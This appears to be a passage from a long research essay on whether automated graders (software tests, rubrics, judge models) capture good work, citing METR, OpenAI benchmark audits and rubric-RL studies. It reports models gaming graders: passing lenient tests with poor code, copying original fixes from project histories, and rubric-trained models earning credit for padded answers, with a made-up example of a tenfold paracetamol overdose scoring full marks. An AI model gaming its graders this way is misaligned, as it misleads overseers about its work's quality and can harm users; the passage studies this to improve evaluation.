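In a comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed that current models need far more training data than people do to become good at something. But he didn't think an automated researcher would need a child's ability to learn in order to discover better learning methods. He thought it would only have to speed up the way AI research already works, by writing the code, analysing results and suggesting further experiments.

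In his example, somebody thinks continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace. A few years later, 5 to 15 years remain, and automation compresses them into 1 to 3, which requires research to go about five times as fast. A fivefold gain is possible in principle if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, but if they have to do a quarter of it, the limit is fourfold. The example therefore depends on automating much more than the coding.

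Kokotajlo's second suggestion bears more directly on whether one model has to be general. He compares a large group of agents to a company within a company. The agents might study their own work, talk to customers, and notice that they lack some skill. They could then use the equivalent of thousands of engineers to build training environments for that skill, train on them, and update the models. If the group needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person but had 10,000 copies collecting it, the group could learn the skill in a tenth of the time a person would take.

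That figure assumes every copy's experience is equally useful. Patel expects sharply diminishing returns, because the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand much less. If 10,000 copies learned only as much as 500 fully independent ones, the group would take twice as long as a person.

In the macrophage example, Patel claims that building a training process for one laboratory's slides costs too much. Such a group of agents could make it cheap, as automated methods have already done for some software environments. But the biologist would still have to tell the agents which dots are macrophages, and her time might be the expensive part. A reader commenting on the essay adds that models make unpredictable mistakes, unlike people learning calculus, whose mistakes a teacher can prepare for, so it is hard to build an environment that catches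 all of a model's mistakes.

Kokotajlo himself says that agents couldn't learn to win a war this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Parts of the billing job have the same limit. Thousands of copies working for thousands of companies could learn a lot about which questions to ask before a migration. But a given company enters the German market only once, under its own circumstances, and if the consequences take a year to appear, adding copies won't make them appear sooner.

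The agents would also have to write their own graders. If they misjudged what counts as a good boundary in a billing system, they would efficiently train themselves to draw the wrong boundaries.

### Whether the ability would be general

The third step assumes that a system able to do the whole of a difficult job would have abilities extending well beyond that job. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen disputes this in *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of informal working notes. He starts with image recognition. A program that perfectly identifies what an image shows can't necessarily outline each object in it, and a program that outlines objects in still images may lose track of them from one frame of a video to the next.

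Nielsen doubts that any narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete. His main example is translation, which some people have considered AI-complete. To translate a novel superbly, a system would have to follow wordplay and allusions over many pages, and grasp how the author expected readers to feel about a change between two characters. Nielsen agrees that this requires an enormous amount of understanding. But even if a system translated difficult mathematics books perfectly and understood the mathematics, it could use that knowledge only to translate. Nobody could ask it a question, and it couldn't prove a theorem or propose a new one.

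Language models have made this example partly out of date. Developers trained them to predict text, which sounds like a narrow task, but the models learned enough from it to translate, explain and write code when people asked in ordinary language. They needed further training to follow such requests well, so Nielsen was right that having knowledge is different from being able to use it.

The billing job also differs from translation because the engineer spends much of it asking and answering questions. A system that can discuss tax rules with a finance director could probably discuss them with other people. Ability at the billing job is therefore more likely to carry over to other work, though we can't tell from this how far.

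Earlier guesses about which problems need general intelligence should make us cautious. At various times people have proposed logic, chess, computer vision and understanding language. Chess is the clearest mistake. It seemed to require general abilities because people use them to play it, but specialised programs that could do nothing else beat the best players.

Language is a more complicated case. Translation services became good enough to use when they could do little else, but today's language models translate as one of many abilities. So the people who linked language to broad ability were partly right, even though the models still lack some abilities that people have. The old lists of AI-complete problems also included dealing with unexpected circumstances in the real world. High-level work is more like that than like chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner.

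*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the most developed alternative to a single general system. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs some kind of task. He argues that the best way to build broad capabilities is to combine well-focused ones, and that high-level design work consists of distinct subtasks. The collection could eventually cover nearly everything people do, partly because AI can also develop new services.

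Drexler argues that abilities that go together in people can be separate in AI systems. A person who is good at one job can usually learn another, but a trained system can be competent without learning anything while it works. A system with broad knowledge can also have a narrow role. His example is again translation, which benefits from extensive knowledge of the world but is still a limited task. This counts against the third step, because an AI might need to know about tax, law and customers to divide a billing system, yet still be unable to act as a lawyer.

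Developers could divide the billing job among four services. The first lists every place in the code that deals with tax, the second proposes several ways to split the system, the third carries out likely change requests on each version and reports how many files it had to edit, and the fourth drafts questions for the finance director. Developers could write a reasonable grader for each service, and together the services would save the engineer a lot of time. But somebody would still have to notice that the change requests leave out Germany, or that the best plan is not to split the system.

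If a person does this, the services do only part of the job, and the argument doesn't imply that they need general intelligence. Another service could do it instead, but it would need the broad judgement that Drexler's approach was meant to divide up. Ngo doubted that focused training would scale as far as Drexler expected, and his doubt seems best founded for this last service.

Drexler's subtitle is *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, so he doesn't deny that the whole collection of services would be general. Kokotajlo's group of agents would be general in a similar way, since it could notice a missing skill in any field and train for it. Both cases suggest that a whole system of models, training and people could be able to take on new work even if no single model could. This is a good objection to equating one model's competence at a job with general intelligence. It is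 less useful to a developer who wanted a small project, because building the whole system is a large one.

### How much narrower the training could be

Some plans for making AI safe depend on a difficult profession being narrower than general intelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes and rejects one such plan, in which a developer first builds a system that is expert or better at AI research, then has it work out how to make AI systems do what people intend, and only then releases a general intelligence. If the argument about high-level work is right, parts of AI research, such as writing code and running experiments, are narrower than general intelligence, but AI research as a whole is not.

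The fourth step, however, has a gap between what the finished system can do and what the developer has to train. A language model already has broad knowledge before it attempts its first billing task. If it also has most of the general ability the job needs, the remaining training could be narrow. It might cover the usual tools, the habit of asking about a company's plans, and the discipline to test a migration properly. The job would still require general ability, but most of it would come from earlier training.

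If a model lacks the general ability, training on more billing migrations may not produce it. Another thousand migrations could then help less than a thousand assignments from accounting, contract law and operations, where the model also has to find out what people need before it can do the work.

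## How well software tests match engineers' judgement

All four positions depend on how much of good work a grader can capture. Software is the best place to study this because its tests are better automatic graders than most professions have. Open-source projects also have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so researchers can compare a test result with an engineer's verdict on the same change.

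### Maintainers and tests on the same changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published the most direct comparison. It asked four maintainers whether they would merge changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

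Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. METR therefore also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate would be 0.34/0.68, or 50%, meaning that they accepted the model's changes half as often as the human-written ones.

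After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while maintainers would have accepted its change on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

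The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject acceptable changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad changes, the models did worse than the adjusted figures suggest. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The resulting scores were still about half the test scores.

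Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. More thorough tests could catch most of the first two kinds of fault. Poor quality is harder to test for, and models differed on it. Claude 4 Opus gained few acceptances over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its changes failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

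There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than test scores.

METR lists several limits of its study. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The issues were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. The newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from late 2025. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models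 in one respect.

METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, covered larger changes. It used 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two big open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes, only four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

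| Fault | Changes that passed the tests (4) | Changes that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing faults | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor quality | 50% | 64% |

The two columns look alike apart from the first row, so passing the tests was a weak indicator of the other qualities, though four changes is a very small sample. METR estimated that each of the four would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough because it came from METR's researchers rather than the maintainers.

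In ordinary use, projects accept agents' work more often than these studies suggest. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on GitHub merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents. But developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and a merge can be weak evidence that the agent's work was good. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reviews research which found that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review, and that people revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests before merging them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 pull requests by hand and concluded that merge rates reflect a project's way of working as well as an agent's ability. METR's blind review is therefore the better standard, even with its 68% baseline.

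### Tests that reject good work

The maintainers in METR's study mostly read code changes that had passed the tests, so they could find tests that were too lenient but hardly any that were too strict. OpenAI started from failures and found tests that were too strict.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem's tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests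 checked for things the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that relied only on the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had information beyond the descriptions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the release notes for the later software version that introduced the option the tests required. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

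OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation a few months later. It explains why in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that estimated 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

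The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept an incomplete fix. On others, a model may have guessed what the tests checked for or found the original solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

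Lenient tests also seem harder to spot. The engineers named them as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with only 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Repeated failures prompt someone to check a test that rejects good work, but when a test accepts bad work, the attempt passes and nobody has a reason to investigate.

OpenAI's audits also matter for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When METR checked this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But that sample wasn't random and came from only three projects. If overly strict tests are as common as OpenAI found, maintainers would have accepted somewhat more of the models' work, and the gap would be a little smaller.

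### What each error teaches a model

When developers use tests as graders in training, both kinds of error change what the model learns. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at part of the billing job. Two are sound, four pass the tests but copy the tax code into a second place, and two fail. Using the GRPO calculation from earlier, the attempts get these advantages:

| Attempts | Number | Scored by the tests | Scored by a maintainer |
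|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Pass, but copy the tax code | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Fail the tests | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

The tests give copying the same reward as good design, so training on them makes the model fail less often but gives it no reason to stop copying. Training on the same four attempts with the maintainer's scores would discourage copying.

A test that is too strict, like the one in Mechanize's example that looked for a particular parameter name, also penalises good work. Say five of the eight attempts are correct, but only one uses the expected name. That attempt gets +2.65, while the other four correct attempts get −0.38, the same as the three wrong ones. In public projects, one reliable way to get the expected name is to remember or look up the original fix, so strict tests also reward the kind of cheating described in the earlier experiments with coding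 environments.

A developer can discard tasks that no attempt solves, which removes the tasks with the strictest tests as well as those that are too hard. To discard tasks whose tests are too lenient, someone has to read the attempts that passed.

### Whether later changes get harder

A maintainer who rejects wordy or badly organised code is partly predicting that it will be hard to change. Several groups have now tested this prediction by making later changes to the code.

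Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from a project and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the original functions' tests. They then gave an agent the same follow-on issue twice, once on the agent's code and once on the human original. Across four models and four benchmarks, the agent solved a smaller share of follow-on issues on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The two versions led to different outcomes on 454 issues, and in 64% of those the agent did better on the human code.

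Common measures of code complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. So part of what looks like poor maintainability may be behaviour the first set of tests didn't cover.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They rebuilt 100 sequences of three successive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Across five coding systems and two underlying models, the agents' success rate on the later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

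The agents did worse starting from their own earlier code than from the developers' code, almost entirely because their own code already had faults. In two-thirds of cases, it was failing tests from an earlier step before the new task began, and only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such code ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the new task was not already done, the agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

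This suggests that a thorough set of tests catches much of what makes agent-written code hard to build on, which is encouraging for graders. But the agents never saw these tests, and somebody at a company would have to write equally thorough ones. The sequences were also short and the developers' changes small, with a median of 17 lines. Naur's compiler took about ten years to become unmanageable, and three small changes can't show whether a design is becoming unmanageable too.

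*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) follows agents for longer and lets them choose the design. It has 36 problems with 196 steps in total. The agent starts from scratch and extends its own code at every step, with no access to the tests. In one problem, it builds a tool for searching Python files, then adds support for two more programming languages, then for a more complex kind of search, and so on. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version has to rewrite much of it at the second step.

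Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function $f$ has a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ counts the separate paths through the function and $SLOC$ its lines of code. Functions with a $CC$ above 10 count as overly complex. A program with one function of 20 paths and 100 lines (mass 200) and ten functions of 4 paths and 25 lines (mass 20 each) has an erosion of 200/400, or 0.5.

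The next table combines the paper's results with results for newer models from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped fund the benchmark.

| | Passes the step's core tests | Passes all the step's tests | Also passes all earlier tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 28% | 15% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
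| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 74% | 30% | 14% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 69% | 32% | 16% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 473 human projects, average | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The first two columns show how much the acceptance rate depends on the thoroughness of the tests. A grader with only the core tests, which cover what the instruction states or shows, would accept 74% of Opus 5.5's steps, while the full set accepts 30%.

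Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of the human projects' histories. They also report that agents' code deteriorates several times faster than people's, but the two rates aren't really comparable, because a step in their benchmark adds a whole feature while a human commit may change a few lines. They checked their measures against human projects, not reviewers' opinions.

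### Putting maintainers' standards into a grader

Some benchmarks now try to grade what maintainers look for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change, called blockers, along with weighted criteria that mattered less. A change with any blocker scores zero.

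Programs check several of these criteria. One runs the agent's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add. Before the tests run, a language model adapts them to the names the agent chose, so that good work isn't rejected for using different names. A judge model assesses readability and whether the code follows project conventions.

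In one task, the agent had to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is correct now, but if somebody changes where the helper sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. No test of the current output could distinguish this code from code that used the helper for every line. The maintainer knew about this risk and required a fix before the code could be merged.

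Opus 4.8 scored highest when the benchmark appeared in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. The new version gives a zero to runs in which the model looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Cognition claims that its graders make 81% fewer errors than those of SWE-bench Pro, but its announcement doesn't report how often they agree with maintainers who didn't help write them. METR's results suggest that such agreement has a limit, because maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. A grader that reproduced the projects' past decisions perfectly would have accepted all 47, and so would have disagreed with the maintainers on roughly a third of them.

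Senior SWE-bench, which Snorkel AI also hosts, counts a task as solved only if the solution is correct and "tasteful". In July 2026 Snorkel AI (2026) reported that three models had tied with 33 such solutions each. Of the 55 tasks that at least one of them solved, all three solved only 13. A model that reaches a senior engineer's standard on one task may therefore miss it on a similar one. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5.5 is now first with 39.3%, and Snorkel removed five tasks after models copied fixes from later releases of the software.

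### Whether the gap is closing

Newer models are clearly better at producing acceptable work. On Senior SWE-bench, Opus 4.8 scored 30.5% in July, nearly nine points below Opus 5.5's current score, although the removal of tasks makes the comparison inexact. It is less clear whether the gap between passing basic tests and doing good work is shrinking. On SlopCodeBench, the difference between scores on the core tests and on the full set for a step was 40 points for Opus 4.5 and is 44 points for Opus 5.5. For OpenAI's models, it fell only slightly, from 39 points with GPT-5.5 to 38 with Astra. At its highest listed effort, Astra writes less wordy code than the average human project contains, but the code's erosion is still well above the human level. Somebody would have to repeat METR's blind review with models from 2026 to settle whether the gap is shrinking.

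Models produce some of the missing quality when users ask for it. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Quality still declined from step to step in most cases, but from a better start. The number of steps at which the model passed every test also fell, from 29 to 18 out of 196. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, attention to quality displaced some attention to tested behaviour. The drop in passes is small enough that chance may explain part of it, though GPT-5.4's passes also fell, by less, under the same instructions.

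A developer could put a measure like erosion into a training reward, but such a measure is easy to game. In the example above, splitting the large function into four pieces of 5 paths each would lower erosion from 0.5 to zero, even if the pieces made no sense separately. Patel and colleagues also found that common complexity measures mostly don't predict trouble, which is another reason not to reward a model for improving them.

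It would be better to reward code on which later changes succeed. The billing task's author had to guess what the company would need next, but an old project's history records the later changes, which makes this approach more practical. The signal is noisy, however. If agents succeed about half the time, distinguishing a 5.6-point difference from chance at the usual significance threshold takes over 600 follow-up tasks on each of two versions of the code. Training can average over many attempts, and a really bad decision would show up sooner, but each follow-up task requires a full attempt by a coding agent.

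The recorded changes also fit the design that the original developers chose. If a project split its billing system in one place, that split will have shaped later requests, and some of them might be harder to carry out in a model's design even if the model chose a better boundary.

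## How well rubrics and model judges grade work without tests

An old software project has tests and a record of later changes, and commercial software tasks often combine tests with rubrics and judge models. Nobody can run a test on a doctor's advice, a contract or a research plan, so rubrics and judge models may have to do most of the grading there.

A rubric grade is accurate only if the judge applies each criterion correctly and the criteria together capture what makes the work good. Either condition can fail, and training then tends to reinforce outputs that score well because of the failure.

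### From a rubric to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the answer and $g_k = 0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

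$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

This score adds the weights of the desired criteria that the answer meets and the undesired criteria that it avoids, then divides the sum by the weight of all the criteria.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
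|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help today | 5 | yes | yes |
| Lists warning signs to watch for | 3 | yes | yes |
| Says to keep feeding the baby | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | no | no |
| Score | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

The long answer also recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. No criterion mentions doses, so this answer still gets full marks and outscores the sound one.

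GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so even a difference of 0.14 can produce large advantages. If four of eight attempts score like the short answer and four like the long one, the long ones each get an advantage of +1.00 and the short ones −1.00. They would get the same advantages if the long answers had passed a test and the short ones had failed it.

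Developers use rubrics anyway because they work better than asking a judge for one overall rating. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which trained models on rubric scores, improved on training with overall ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 39. HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics, so some of the gain there may come from models learning to write the kind of answer that rubrics favour. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem.

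### How closely judges agree with experts

Researchers usually check a judge model by having experts grade the same answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 medical studies in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with three legal experts on 79% of rubric items. Two graders who guessed would agree on about half of these items, so the judge's agreement rate was about 59% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

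Averages like these include many easy items. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, describes a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. The review also finds that rubric judges err mostly by accepting work they should reject.

Experts disagree with each other too. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each graded 4,052 rubric items. They agreed with each other 81% of the time, while judge models agreed with them 85% of the time. *FinTrace* (2026) found a similar pattern when grading the quality of final answers to financial tasks. Its judge scored 0.72 for agreement with the human consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the human graders scored 0.57 for agreement with each other. *FinTrace* explains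 that it compared the judge with the average of the human scores, which partly cancels out differences between strict and lenient graders.

So a judge can match the average expert better than experts match each other, but the average isn't always a good standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 judge models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The official grading rules fully covered ten of the answers, and all 29 graders gave those similar scores. The other five reached the correct conclusion but left out a decisive legal citation, and the rules didn't cover that omission. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

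Both readings were coherent, but none of the 26 models graded the way the third examiner did. A developer who picked the judge that agreed most with the three examiners would therefore train models on the majority view without having decided that it was right. Averaging the examiners' scores wouldn't help much, because 7, 7 and 1 average to 5, which no examiner gave.

A detailed rubric makes model judges more accurate. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' grades rose from 0.20 without a rubric to 0.63 with one, although someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used without the rubric. The human graders agreed closely. Their disagreements were rarely about the numbers and mostly about whether the work was easy to verify, maintainable and reliable, which are also the qualities that software tests miss.

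*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judge models agree more with each other but didn't make them agree more with people.

### Training against a judge that makes mistakes

These studies test a judge on a fixed set of answers. In training, the answers change in whatever direction raises the score, so the judge's mistakes matter more.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. In each field, they did one run with a weak, cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions per field with the same rubrics, but its scores didn't affect training.

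Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the model newly met according to its training judge and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison, in which frontier models rated answers without seeing the rubric.

| Field and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel | New credit the panel rejected | Change in overall quality (7-point scale) |
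|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong | 92% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 92% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

By the end of the weak medical run, nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent new progress was credit that the whole panel rejected. The training score kept rising, but the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in rejected credit under the weak judge.

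In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. For example, a rubric for the billing job might ask how the engineer will move half-processed invoices and who will check them, and a judge could give full credit to a plan that never mentions checking. In other cases, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same.

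This difference is hard to predict from ordinary agreement studies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with human experts on a separate set of medical answers, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. The gap was about four points on these fixed answers but very large in training, because a model in training learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

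The panel is also an imperfect standard. Its members scored 79.7 to 80.9 against the same medical experts, no better than the strong judge, so some of the 15 to 21% in the second row may be the panel's mistakes. Each member also agreed with the other two at least 95% of the time, which suggests they share many of their errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They collect the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability the model assigns to those answers without the rubric. During training, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. A developer could use it to stop a run before the answers get worse.

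In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model's medical answers an average score of 0.75 when the model could see the rubric. When it couldn't see the rubric, the model never came close to that score, even after training. So the untrained model could already meet most of the criteria if it was told what they were. It was much worse at working out which points mattered, and training on the rubric only partly taught it to do this.

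### A rubric that leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give full marks to the dangerous answer about the baby. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this second kind of failure in the medical training run that used the strong judge. When the panel models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%.

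On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics gave 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to avoiding faults or getting facts right. This imbalance is hard to prevent, because an expert can list the main points of a good answer but not all the ways to be wrong. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for content, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the criteria for accuracy and avoiding faults than before. Training had shifted the model's performance toward what the score measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict.

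The earlier rubric for the billing job has the same weakness. One of its criteria gives credit if "the plan includes a way to reverse the migration if it fails". A model can meet this criterion by adding a paragraph headed "Rollback", even if the rollback wouldn't work.

This result calls for some caution. The instructions for grading without a rubric told judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it heavily penalizes the trained model's style. The researchers also ran each training set-up only once and did not test whether adding more negative criteria would have prevented the decline.

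### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal using criteria that doctors had written. After the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question (coverage) rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on (appropriateness) fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This second set includes criteria such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

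The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

The researchers think the main fault is that the reward adds up the criteria, so a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by including many easy points. They tested this without training a model, by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

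The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the work meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a serious fault that cancels the group's credit.

In the example of the baby, one group could contain getting medical help and avoiding aspirin (weight 9), with a failure clause for dangerous treatment advice. The other could contain the warning signs and feeding (weight 5). The short answer now scores 9/14, or 0.64, because it leaves out feeding. The long one scores 5/14, or 0.36, because the overdose cancels the first group. The better answer scores higher, but only because the failure clause was broad enough to cover a mistake nobody had listed.

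| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Making answers shorter barely helped, so length alone wasn't the problem. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. In medicine, a judge that read the whole list and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the benefit comes from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler versions recovered at most 3.2.

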